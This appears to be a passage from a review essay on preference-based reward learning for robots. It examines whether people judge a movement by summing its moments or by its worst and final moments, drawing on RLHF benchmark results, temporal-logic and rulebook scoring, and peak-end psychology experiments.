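In the mazes, the transformer did much better than the step-by-step model both with human labels and with the program's labels, which are additive by construction. A large lead can therefore appear even when the labels don't depend on memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a reward that is easier for the robot to learn from.

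The hopper and walker results are more suggestive, because the transformer's lead there is large only with human labels. But about 18 of the 21 points of that lead come from one hopper dataset, where the step-by-step model scored 12 with a standard deviation of 30. The models scored almost the same on the two walker datasets.

Memory without the weights did not reliably help either. With human labels, the LSTM did worse than the step-by-step model on the arm tasks overall and in both large mazes.

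Kim and colleagues also looked at the weights on two clips from a maze. The weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal in one clip and when it flipped over in the other. We would expect this if people judge movements by their most striking moments, but two clips are only an illustration.

### Labels from a crowd

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with labels from about 100 paid crowd workers, none of whom had experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers made 2,000 comparisons for each dataset, using detailed instructions and five worked examples. Yuan and colleagues discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a set labelled by experts.

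They trained robots on the learned rewards with three algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), and ran each one three times. Each pair in the table gives the score with the step-by-step model, then the score with a transformer like that of Kim and colleagues. The words after each robot's name describe the recorded movements it learned from. "Medium" data come from a partly trained robot, "replay" data from its earlier practice, and "expert" data include expert movements. "Play" and "diverse" mazes differ in how the ant's starting points and goals were chosen.

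| Dataset | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 78 → 79 | 76 → 77 | 26 → 84 |
| Walker, replay | 67 → 57 | 21 → 2 | 47 → 62 |
| Walker, expert | 109 → 109 | 93 → 99 | 75 → 111 |
| Hopper, medium | 51 → 68 | 55 → 63 | 48 → 99 |
| Hopper, replay | 87 → 23 | 2 → 53 | 26 → 41 |
| Hopper, expert | 94 → 111 | 57 → 57 | 97 → 91 |
| Cheetah, medium | 43 → 43 | 43 → 44 | 35 → 47 |
| Cheetah, replay | 38 → 39 | 42 → 41 | 39 → 30 |
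| Cheetah, expert | 91 → 92 | 63 → 65 | 74 → 81 |
| Small maze | 74 → 68 | 64 → 91 | 90 → 92 |
| Small maze, diverse | 55 → 64 | 7 → 23 | 52 → 60 |
| Medium maze, play | 72 → 65 | 60 → 65 | 0 → 0 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 63 → 65 | 47 → 70 | 0 → 0 |
| Large maze, play | 50 → 45 | 44 → 19 | 0 → 0 |
| Large maze, diverse | 22 → 30 | 0 → 33 | 0 → 0 |

Nine more datasets showed a robot hand turning a pen, opening a door or using a hammer. The average score on these rose from 49 to 54 with IQL, from 40 to 42 with CQL and from 2 to 6 with TD3BC. Most of the rise with IQL came from one hammer dataset, where the step-by-step scores had a standard deviation of 62.

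Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average. Its average was higher for every combination of algorithm and task type except IQL on the walker, hopper and cheetah, where using the transformer lowered the average from 73 to 69. But with IQL, which they found the most consistent of the three algorithms, the transformer was ahead on only 13 of the 24 datasets.

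These scores may have little to do with people's choices. On the hopper's replay data, the transformer lowered the score by 64 points with IQL but raised it by 51 with CQL and 16 with TD3BC, although the crowd's labels were the same each time. When Kim and colleagues used IQL on the same dataset with their own labels, the transformer raised the score from 12 to 85.

### Is the lead larger with human labels?

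If the transformer helps because people's judgements depend on history, it should help more with human labels than with additive labels from a program. We can check this because Yuan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on both kinds of label. Each pair of numbers below gives the transformer's average lead over the step-by-step model, first with the program's labels and then with human labels.

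| Study and algorithm | Walker, hopper and cheetah | Mazes | Arm or hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, IQL | 1 → 21 | 24 → 29 | 0 → 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, IQL | −4 → −4 | −1 → 0 | 2 → 5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CQL | 1 → 6 | 16 → 13 | −1 → 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TD3BC | −11 → 20 | −7 → 2 | 3 → 4 |

(Kim and colleagues did not include the cheetah.)

Before rounding, the lead was larger with human labels in 10 of the 12 cases. This is probably the best evidence in either study that human labels contain something the step-by-step models miss. It is still weak because many of the differences are small, the large ones depend on a few erratic datasets, and the three algorithms in the second study share the same labels.

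The missing part need not be memory, either. People marked down robots that were falling or upside down, which the task reward could ignore. A step-by-step reward can penalise being upside down if the state includes the robot's orientation, but a small network may learn that penalty less well than a transformer.

More recent work has not settled the question. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes step-by-step scoring as the most common approach and uses it and a newer transformer, PrefMMT, as baselines. The paper uses crowdsourced labels for the locomotion and maze tasks, but again measures performance by the trained robots' scores and success rates.

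### Judging respect by the order of actions

Some people say that order matters to them. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people to judge whether an agent in a grid world behaved respectfully. The grid contained four orchards, each owned by a different agent, with apples to eat and garbage to pick up. The participants explained their views to a chatbot, then all labelled the same 50 trajectories.

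Blair and colleagues found 12 features in the explanations, and several of these features involved more than one moment. Some participants cared whether the agent picked up garbage before eating apples, or how long it stayed in other agents' orchards. Others excused an intrusion if the other agent had intruded first. Blair and colleagues conclude that reward models need to consider sequences of actions as well as single states.

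Not all of these features require memory. Time in someone else's orchard is a sum, with one point for each step spent there. The order of garbage and apples can often be a sum too, because the grid shows any remaining garbage, so a per-step reward can penalise eating an apple before the garbage is gone. Excusing retaliation does require memory, because the agents' current positions do not show who intruded first.

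Unlike the robot studies, this one measured how well models predicted held-out human judgements. A language model given whole trajectories and each participant's full conversation with the chatbot reached a balanced accuracy of 68% (chance is 50%). A small neural network trained on 30 labels from the same person reached 59%, as did a language model given whole trajectories but not the later part of the conversation, in which the chatbot suggested other features to consider. The extra 9 points therefore came from that part of the conversation, not from access to history.

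A network trained on everyone's labels together reached only 48%, because people had different ideas of respect. Pooling labels in crowdsourced datasets could similarly hide a rule that only some people follow. The study is also only loosely related to robot motion, and someone can find an agent disrespectful without preferring that it move differently.

### What else could explain a better fit

A model with memory may fit human labels better just because it is a better network. If people add up squared discomfort, for example, a network that learns the squaring well will fit their labels better than one that learns it badly, even though the true rule has no memory. Kim and colleagues compared their transformer with a simple two-layer network that had a different learning rate. Yuan and colleagues combined three step-by-step networks but used a single transformer. They also limited the output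 of the step-by-step networks to between −1 and 1, which restricts how much one disastrous step can lower the total score.

The transformer also receives each step's position in the clip, so it could give late steps more weight without using what happened earlier.

If the state is incomplete, memory can improve a model's fit even when people simply add up their reactions to each step. Suppose the arm spills some of the drink and every later step is unpleasant because the cup is dripping. If the state records only the arm's position, a model needs to remember the spill to predict the person's discomfort, but it needs no memory if the state also records that the cup is dripping. The same applies to the hopper that Kim and colleagues taught to do double backflips with 300 human comparisons. The step-by-step reward failed at this, but the task depends on how many times the hopper has already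 rotated, which a single state does not show.

For a roboticist who only wants a working robot, these distinctions may not matter much. To find out how people judge movements, we would need to compare versions of the same network that differ only in the information they can use:

- The reward for each step depends on that step alone, and all steps have equal weight.
- The reward also depends on earlier steps, but the weights stay equal.
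- The reward depends on the current step alone, but the weights depend on the whole clip.
- The rewards depend on earlier steps and the weights depend on the whole clip.

Blocking some of the attention in a transformer would produce all four versions without changing its size. Each version should receive the step's position in the clip and everything physical that a viewer can see, including speeds and spills. The measure should be test loss on human comparisons, as in the delivery-van experiment, using clips and people that were not in the training data.

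Running the same test with additive labels generated by a program would show how much of any gap comes from the networks themselves. If history still helps more with human labels, the state may still omit something nobody thought of. Swapping the openings of clips can address this.

None of these studies made this comparison. Yuan and colleagues built their crowdsourced datasets for reuse, so only the clips with swapped openings would need new human labels.

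## Scoring whole paths by worst moments, ranked rules and combined features

A researcher can choose a rule for scoring a whole path, instead of having a network learn how moments combine, and check the scores against people's judgements. Several groups have tried rules other than sums. Their scores often agree with people's judgements, but sums tend to agree about as well.

### One bad moment makes a bad path

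For *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) built a website where people watched short videos of a robot moving through a living room or bedroom and marked parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. Passing between a person and the television might be marked bad, for example. The researchers collected labels for 2,500 videos set in 122 simulated rooms. They turned the labels into scores of 5, 3 and 1, and gave each path the score of its worst part, because they reasoned that one bad waypoint (a point along the path) makes the whole path bad.

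This is the worst-moment rule, which Jain and colleagues assumed without testing. Under it, a path with five bad stretches and a path with one both score 1. People labelled parts of videos but never judged a whole one, so the labels can't show whether five bad stretches are worse than one. Asking people which of two whole videos they preferred would have tested the rule.

The cost function that Jain and colleagues fitted does not follow the rule either. It multiplies the waypoint costs, and because logarithms turn products into sums, it ranks paths exactly as a sum of per-waypoint scores would. The table shows how often each method put two paths in the wrong order, where the correct order depends on their worst parts.

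| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 52% | 48% |
| Staying far from objects | 46% | 42% |
| Counting interruptions, using an expert's rules | 30% | 23% |
| Learned cost, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| Learned cost, trained on the other type of room | 27% | 17% |

The standard errors are 3 to 6 percentage points, so in bedrooms the learned cost was not clearly better than counting interruptions. Still, an additive model predicted worst-moment scores fairly well, probably because a path with one very bad moment also tends to have a high total.

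### "Always" and "eventually"

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "always stay below the speed limit" or "eventually reach the goal". It gives each path a score, called robustness, which is positive if the path meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't.

Suppose the requirement is that discomfort in the cup handover always stays below 10. The margin at each step is 10 minus the discomfort. The score for "always" is the smallest margin over time, so path A scores 8 and paths B and C score 2. This is the worst-moment rule again, and it violates memorylessness unless the state records the smallest margin so far. The score for "eventually" is the largest margin over time, because one success is enough. Joining two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of their scores, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

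Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies the margins by positive weights before taking the minimum or maximum. With a weight of 0.5 on the last step and 1 on the others, A scores 4, B scores 2 and C scores 1. The formula now ranks the path with the lurch at the end below the path with the same lurch halfway.

Weights can also balance one requirement against another. Suppose the person also wants the cup to come within 5 cm of their hand at some point:

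always (discomfort below 10) and eventually (distance below 5 cm)

Path A brings the cup within 4 cm, a margin of 1, and path B brings it within 1 cm, a margin of 4.

| Path | Smallest discomfort margin | Largest distance margin | Score with equal weights | Score with distance weighted by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

B is better with equal weights, but A is better with a weight of 5 on distance. If the weight on discomfort is 1, A is better whenever the weight on distance is above 2, so when a person chooses A, the robot can infer that they weight distance more than twice as heavily as discomfort. Learning from comparisons means searching for weights that give the chosen path the higher score in as many pairs as possible.

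A path that breaks the formula cannot rank higher than one that satisfies it, whatever the weights. For example, a path with a discomfort of 12 has a margin of −2, which stays negative when multiplied by any positive weight.

### Temporal logic with drivers, robots and racing cars

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) used this method to predict people's choices between simulated drives. In one scenario the car stopped at a stop sign, and in the other it approached a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scenario, eight people each compared 50 pairs of drives, all of which obeyed the traffic rule. The researchers fitted weights to 35 of each person's answers, predicted the other 15, and repeated this for ten random splits.

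| Model | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic, best of 1,000 random sets of weights | 77% | 91% |
| Weighted sum of features with the logistic rule | 76% | 88% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 77% | 89% |

The differences are small given how few people were studied. The comparison also can't show whether people judge a path by adding up its moments or by its worst one, because the other models did not use per-step rewards. Their features included measures of how quickly the car's motion varied and the unweighted temporal logic score.

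The models differed far more on pairs in which one drive broke the stop-sign rule. After training on one participant's choices between lawful drives, the weighted sum favoured the lawful drive in only 40% of these pairs and the classifier in 31%. Adding 50 such pairs to the training data raised these figures to 87% and 100%. The temporal logic model is guaranteed to favour the lawful drive, so it scored 100% both times. But the traffic rule, not the participant, determined the correct answers, and Karagulle and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes prefer an illegal rolling stop to a full one. The guarantee is a good reason to use the formula as a car's objective, but it does not make the formula a better description of people's preferences.

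Random search can miss the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) takes logarithms so that weights add to the margins instead of multiplying them. It also removes the parts of each formula that cannot affect a path's score. A standard optimisation program can then search for the weights that satisfy the most comparisons.

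The researchers first tried this on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions, continue to a third and avoid an unsafe area. They constructed the preferences themselves, from five pairs of paths. Reversing one of these preferences changed the robot's route.

They also applied the method to Formula 1 races at Monza, learning weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races to predict the finishing order in 2025. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. Among cars that finished, it ordered 82% of pairs correctly, about the same as random search on average. With the other cars included, it scored 85%, compared with 79% for random search.

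Cars that complete a race are ranked by total time, which is a sum over laps, yet a formula built from minimums and maximums ordered four fifths of the pairs correctly. These results don't measure human judgement, but if such a formula predicts people's choices equally well, people could still be judging a path by adding up scores for its parts.

A formula may also fit well because it can fit almost anything. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. In their smallest example, two requirements are joined by "and", and four paths have these margins:

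| Path | First margin | Second margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. If the second weight is 100 times the first, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4. At 10 times, it is 2, 1, 3, 4, and at twice, it is 2, 3, 1, 4. Ratios below 1 give the mirror images of these orders, so the formula can produce 6 of the 24 possible rankings. The paper lists seven, but two of those require the ratio to be both above and below 1, and it omits one possible ranking. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 rankings possible, even though exactly the same paths satisfy both versions.

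Karagulle and colleagues could not confirm that a realistic navigation formula can produce every ranking of 12 similar robot paths. They showed that the same formula can produce every ranking of some set of 45 signals, although a real robot might not be able to follow them. If a formula can produce every ranking of the paths in an experiment, some weights will fit whatever ranking a person gives, so the fit is no evidence that the person judges by worst moments.

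### Rules that no gain can buy off

Weighted scores usually let a path make up for doing badly on one requirement by doing well on another. A rulebook prevents this by ranking the requirements. In the simplest version, the better of two paths is the one that violates the top requirement less severely, and lower requirements matter only if the paths tie on the top one.

Suppose the rules for the handover are, in order of priority, to avoid touching the person's face, to keep discomfort below 5 and to finish quickly. A one-minute path that follows the first two rules is better than a three-second path that reaches a discomfort of 6, and it would still be better however much time the other path saved.

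A weighted sum can give the same ranking if each rule is simply kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of 2ᵐ for each broken rule, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules. With a top rule, a second rule and two tied at the bottom, the penalties are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8, more than the 6 for breaking all the others. Fixed weights fail only when the size of a breach matters and has no limits, because even a tiny breach of a high rule must then outweigh a huge breach of a lower one.

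A rulebook also leaves open how to score each rule over time. Chang and colleagues score a car's clearance from other vehicles by its worst moment, but add up its distance from the lane centre over the whole drive.

They tested their rulebook on the Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset from 2021 in which people compared alternative drives through 92 traffic scenarios. For each pair of drives, they used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate which one people as a group preferred, and checked whether the rulebook ranked that drive higher. The other models in the table come from the team behind the dataset.

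| Model | Agreement with the group |
|---|---|
| Rulebook | 80.9% |
| Rulebook with thresholds fitted to the data | 81.8% |
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | 82.3% |

Each figure varies by about two or three points depending on how the researchers split the data, so no model is clearly best. Logistic regression combines its inputs in a weighted sum, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Its predictions still matched people's preferences nearly as often as the rulebook's did.

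The median annotator agreed with the group about 84% of the time, so Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's disagreement to differences between people. But a model that captured the group's taste well could agree with the group more than 84% of the time.

In a smaller test, Chang and colleagues scored vehicle clearance in each drive by the sum of all breaches instead of the worst one. This changed only six of the rulebook's predictions and lowered agreement from 80.97% to 80.92%. The two scoring methods almost always favour the same drive in this dataset, so these data cannot show which one people use. Finding out would require pairs like paths A and B of the handover, where the path with the worse moment has the better total. Because of the dataset's limitations, the researchers also left out passenger comfort, where a single unpleasant moment might matter most.

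Letting the order of the rules vary between scenarios raised agreement by five points, to 86%. Chang and colleagues kept the most safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions, at the top and rearranged the other four groups of rules. For each scenario, they chose whichever of the 24 possible orders best fitted its labels. They then measured agreement on the same labels, so part of the gain probably comes from fitting noise.

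Some of it may be real, though. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The standard rulebook favours evasive manoeuvres such as changing lanes, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing breaches that the car causes from those that others cause. An additive model could make the same distinction if the state recorded who was approaching whom.

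### Preferring a middle value

People can also combine a movement's features without using a weighted sum, whether or not they add up its moments. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) models this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar movements have similar rewards and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The Gaussian process can learn that people like a medium speed best. A linear reward cannot represent this preference, because it can only rise steadily with speed, fall steadily or stay the same.

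Ten people taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9, then compared pairs of shots. The robot had only the speed and angle of each shot, not the locations of the targets. After 15 comparisons chosen to be informative, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of each person's answers to new questions, compared with 62% for a linear reward. On average, people rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear reward's best shot 3.4.

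Bıyık and colleagues designed this task so that a linear reward would fail. The best shot under a linear reward always lies near a corner of the range of speeds and angles, so it won't hit a target in the middle. They acknowledge that a linear reward could succeed with different features, such as the distance from the ball to each target. The study also doesn't test adding rewards over time, since each shot has only one speed and one angle.

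### A trade-off that no weighted sum selects

Even when less is always better for every feature, a weighted sum can miss sensible compromises. Suppose a robot can hand over the cup in three ways, with these total costs:

| Path | Delay | Discomfort | Sum | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Wide detour | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Many people might choose the middle path, but it never has the lowest weighted sum of delay and discomfort. Let w be the weight on delay and v the weight on discomfort, both positive. The middle path beats the direct one only if 6w + 6v < w + 9v, which means 5w < 3v. It beats the detour only if 6w + 6v < 9w + v, which means 5v < 3w. Adding these conditions gives 5(w + v) < 3(w + v), which is impossible.

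Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, propose scoring a path by its largest weighted cost instead. With equal weights, the middle path is then the best of the three. More generally, some choice of weights selects any path that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other path improves on one cost without making another worse. (A very small multiple of the plain sum breaks ties.)

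If delay and discomfort are each summed over the steps, a weighted sum of the two totals is also a sum over steps, but the larger of the two totals is not. Suppose one ending adds 3 to delay and 1 to discomfort, while another adds 1 to delay and 3 to discomfort. After an opening with a delay of 5 and no discomfort, the larger total is 8 with the first ending and 6 with the second, so the quicker ending is better. After an opening with a discomfort of 5 and no delay, the larger total is 6 with the first ending and 8 with the second, so the gentler ending is better. It seems reasonable to hurry when late and take more care when someone is already uncomfortable. A plain sum can express this preference only if the state records both running totals. The experiment with swapped openings would detect this dependence on the opening.

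Wilde and colleagues tested the weighted maximum only in simulation. They used a map of 1,000 points and two costs, path length and closeness to obstacles, each summed along the path. With 200 random sets of weights, the weighted sum produced 11 distinct trade-offs and the weighted maximum produced 40. The simulation did not test whether people want these additional choices. Wilde and colleagues leave learning people's preferences with this rule to future work.

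### The cost of planning

The weighted maximum makes planning harder when the planner searches a map for a route. When costs are summed, the planner only needs to store the lowest-cost route to each point, because that route stays the best way to reach the point whatever comes next. With a weighted maximum, a route that is worse so far may end up better, so the planner must keep every route that no other route matches or beats on all costs. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For planners that adjust a continuous path instead, the weighted maximum is not fundamentally harder than the sum.

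On a map of 2,000 points, Wilde and colleagues also sped up planning by limiting the planner to 50 stored routes per point. The resulting paths were at most 0.1% worse than the best possible. Planning took on average 250 times as long as a standard search with a weighted sum, but less than three seconds. Using an estimate of the remaining distance cut this to less than 35 times as long, or under half a second.

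*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds paths of similar quality to those from earlier weighted-maximum planners, 10 to 100 times faster. It starts with a complete path, removes a random stretch and reconnects the ends using a weighted sum with new weights. It repeats this many times and keeps the best path it finds. This works because a weighted sum can often find the right route for a short stretch even when it cannot do so for the whole journey.

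They also prove that, with n costs and the same weights, the path an ordinary weighted sum selects has a largest weighted cost at most n times the lowest possible. In the handover example, the direct path has a largest cost of 9 and the middle path has 6, so the ratio is 1.5, below the limit of 2.

### The case for the weighted sum

A weighted sum needs only one weight per feature, so a robot can learn it from few answers. This matters because people tire quickly, and Karagulle and colleagues found in the driving study that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster than the Gaussian process, although the Gaussian process could eventually match it. Gaussian processes also become slow to compute with many features.

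The sum is also easy to inspect and repair. If it doesn't capture sudden lurches, an engineer can add the worst moment as another feature and keep the same learning method, although the score is then no longer additive over time. For someone who only needs to predict choices between ordinary movements, the one- or two-point gap between logistic regression and the rulebook may not justify a more complicated model.

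Robots also use these models to find the best movement, which is a harder test than predicting choices between ordinary ones. A planner searches for whatever the model scores highest, so it can pick a movement that the model has mistakenly overrated. In the mini-golf study, a Gaussian process trained on randomly chosen questions predicted 62% of answers, the same as the linear reward. But people rated its best shot 5.1 out of 9, compared with 3.4 for the linear reward's. With only ten people, that gap could be chance, but we would expect it if the linear reward kept giving its highest scores to shots at the corners.

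## How people rate a robot or a ride afterwards

Robot researchers who compare scoring rules rarely know how a person felt at each moment of a movement. Psychologists who study memories of pain and pleasure often have this information, because they ask people to report their feelings both during an experience and afterwards. They can then check which way of combining the moment-by-moment reports best matches the final judgement. For short, intense experiences, the sum of those reports matches it poorly.

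### The cold-water experiment

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

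The students also reported their discomfort on a dial throughout. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so constant reporting did not cause the preference for it.

The long trial contains all the discomfort of the short one and more, so anyone minimising total discomfort would choose the short one. The peak–end rule predicts the choice of the long trial, because the worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad and the long one ended better.

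An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman shows the same pattern in numbers. People read lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the list 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than the list 2, 5, 8. Here are the scores under several rules, where lower is better:

| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 19 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 |
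| Average of worst and last | 8 | 6 |
| Total, with the last rating counted three times | 31 | 27 |

Only the plain total favours the shorter list. The last row is also a sum, provided the state records which step is last, so this result does not refute every additive model. A sum could also fit the choices in the cold-water experiment if it scored the warmer water as pleasant, but the students all took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to, which suggests that they did not find it pleasant.

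### Duration neglect

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, review several experiments in which the length of an experience hardly affected how people judged it. In one, people watched short films, some pleasant and some gruesome, in versions of about 45 or 120 seconds. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with the average of the peak and the end (0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for gruesome ones). Once the researchers accounted for that average, the correlation with duration was close to zero. Results were similar for colonoscopy patients, whose procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The correlation between duration and overall rating was only 0.03.

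Most students in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge when they chose. But Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people anticipated.

Duration neglect would mean that people rate a robot's slow, mildly uncomfortable handover about the same as a quick one with the same discomfort per second. Such ratings would fit a model that averages discomfort over time, not one that adds it up.

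Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe another experiment that looks more like a typical comparison of robot clips. People heard two unpleasant sounds, one right after the other, and chose which one to hear again. One sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the other was the same sound followed by four seconds at 66 decibels. People tended to choose the longer one, and the preference persisted over ten decisions.

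People's preferences also depend on how they compare the options. They almost always chose a short cold-water trial over a long one when they compared descriptions of the two directly, but most favoured the long one when they judged such descriptions one at a time. Viewers may therefore give a different answer when two robot videos play side by side than when the same videos play one after the other, because side by side they can see directly that one contains everything in the other.

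### Preferences for sequences that improve

People also care about order when they plan future events. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 1993 that people planning a sequence tend to prefer one that gets better over time. Someone who would want a single good dinner as soon as possible may still schedule it after an ordinary one when planning both. Giving later events more weight can explain this preference. But Loewenstein and Prelec also found violations of separability, the assumption that a sequence is worth the sum of its parts, and no weighting by time can explain these violations.

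Planning an order and remembering one may be different processes. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 66 men rated photographs of women individually, then rated their overall satisfaction with sequences of four or seven. The order in which the men chose to see photographs did not correlate with how they rated sequences afterwards. If the same is true of robot motion, we can't predict how people will rate a handover by asking them beforehand how they would like it to unfold.

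### Long or mixed experiences

In the photograph experiment, the average rating of the pictures predicted satisfaction better than the peak–end rule did, although the peak and the end also had some predictive value. Predictions improved when the model let earlier pictures lose influence over time, and the rate of loss correlated with each man's working memory. Lim and colleagues also let this rate depend on how much he liked the picture. If each picture's influence depends only on its appeal and how long ago he saw it, the score is still a sum over steps, so a lasting effect of striking moments need not refute additivity.

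Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, tested the peak–end rule with a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The viewer sees the film through the eyes of an android. Two scientists bring the android to life and celebrate, then one kills the other and turns on the viewer. The average rating of the film's episodes predicted the 40 students' overall ratings better than the peak and the end did.

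The worst and last episodes of that film had an average rating of about 3.1, and all the episodes averaged about 4.9. Yet the students rated the whole film 5.9 immediately afterwards, so a terrible moment near the end did not dominate their judgement. However, they rated the separate episodes only after the film, so those ratings also relied on memory. Many people also enjoy films with grim endings, but they are less likely to enjoy an unpleasant handover.

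*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined many such studies and found a large peak–end effect, stronger than the effect of duration or the beginning. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined correlation as 0.58 and notes that the overall average predicts ratings about as well. In its review, the average predicted ratings best for whole days and holidays, and the influence of the peak and end weakened about three to seven weeks after the event. The peak–end rule seems to work best for intense experiences with distinct parts.

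The peak, the end and the average usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to choose between the rules. Totals and worst moments similarly rose and fell together for the drives in the rulebook study.

### Why anyone would judge by a single moment

Limited memory is one possible explanation. Kosheleva, Ceberio and Kreinovich, in *Peak-End Rule*, imagine a person who stores one number for each stretch of an experience and merges the numbers of neighbouring stretches. They impose five conditions on the merging:

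- Two equally good stretches merge into one that is just as good.
- Improving a stretch never makes the result worse.
- Small changes to a stretch have small effects.
- It does not matter which neighbours merge first.
- Multiplying every number by the same amount multiplies the result by that amount.

A proof shows that only four rules satisfy all five conditions: keeping the highest number, the lowest, the first or the last. A simple average breaks the fourth condition because the result depends on which stretches are merged first. For three stretches rated 0, 0 and 8, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 4, while starting with the last two gives 2.

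This explains why someone might judge by the peak or by the end, but not why they would average the two. Averaging them also breaks the fourth condition, because stretches with values 8, 0 and 0 give 2 or 4 depending on which pair is merged first. The argument also depends on storing a single number. Someone who remembers how long each stretch lasted can calculate the true average, which takes no more memory than storing the worst moment and the latest one.

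### A robot arm that fails first, halfway or last

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues tested whether the order of a robot's successes and failures affects how people judge it (*Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*). People watched six videos of a robot arm collecting parts for a small table. The arm delivered all the required parts in two videos, some in two and none in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but the failures came first, in the middle or last. After each video, people rated the arm's competence. They then played a short memory game and rated the robot as a whole. The analysis included 53 people, about 18 for each order.

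On a scale from 1 to 7, recalled competence was 2.01 when the failures came last, 2.93 when they came first and 2.88 when they came in the middle. Trust followed the same pattern, at 2.59, 3.68 and 3.65. The difference appeared only when people looked back, since the ratings they gave between videos averaged about the same for all three orders (3.61, 3.46 and 3.73).

This result refutes a sum or average that gives every video the same weight, but it leaves several other rules standing. Suppose a full delivery is worth 7, a partial one 4 and a failure 1:

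| Rule | Failures first | Failures in the middle | Failures last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, with weights rising steadily from 1 to 6 | 5.1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Average, with the last video counted five times | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Average of worst and last video | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Recalled competence | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.01 |

The first two orders are nearly equal and the third is lower, and this pattern matters more than the absolute levels. Steadily rising weights do not produce it, although with groups this small, a moderate gap between the first two orders could have gone unnoticed. Either extra weight on the last video or the peak–end rule does produce it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because every order contains the same worst video.

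Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, found the opposite effect of timing. Six people each spent time with a domestic robot in a house on six visits over three weeks. For three of them, the robot made serious mistakes on the first day, telling a visitor something private about them and supposedly leaving the gas on. For the other three, it made the same mistakes on the last day. At the end, the researchers staged a fire alarm and asked who should deal with the fire. Two of the three who saw the late mistakes left it to the robot, and the third chose to work with the robot. None of the three who saw the early mistakes relied on the robot.

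Six people are far too few to establish an effect of timing. The questionnaire answers also conflict with the choices. The people who called the fire brigade after early mistakes rated the robot's reliability at 6.17 out of 7, while those who trusted it after late mistakes rated it at 4.17. If this discrepancy is real, a rating given afterwards can poorly predict even what the same person will choose.

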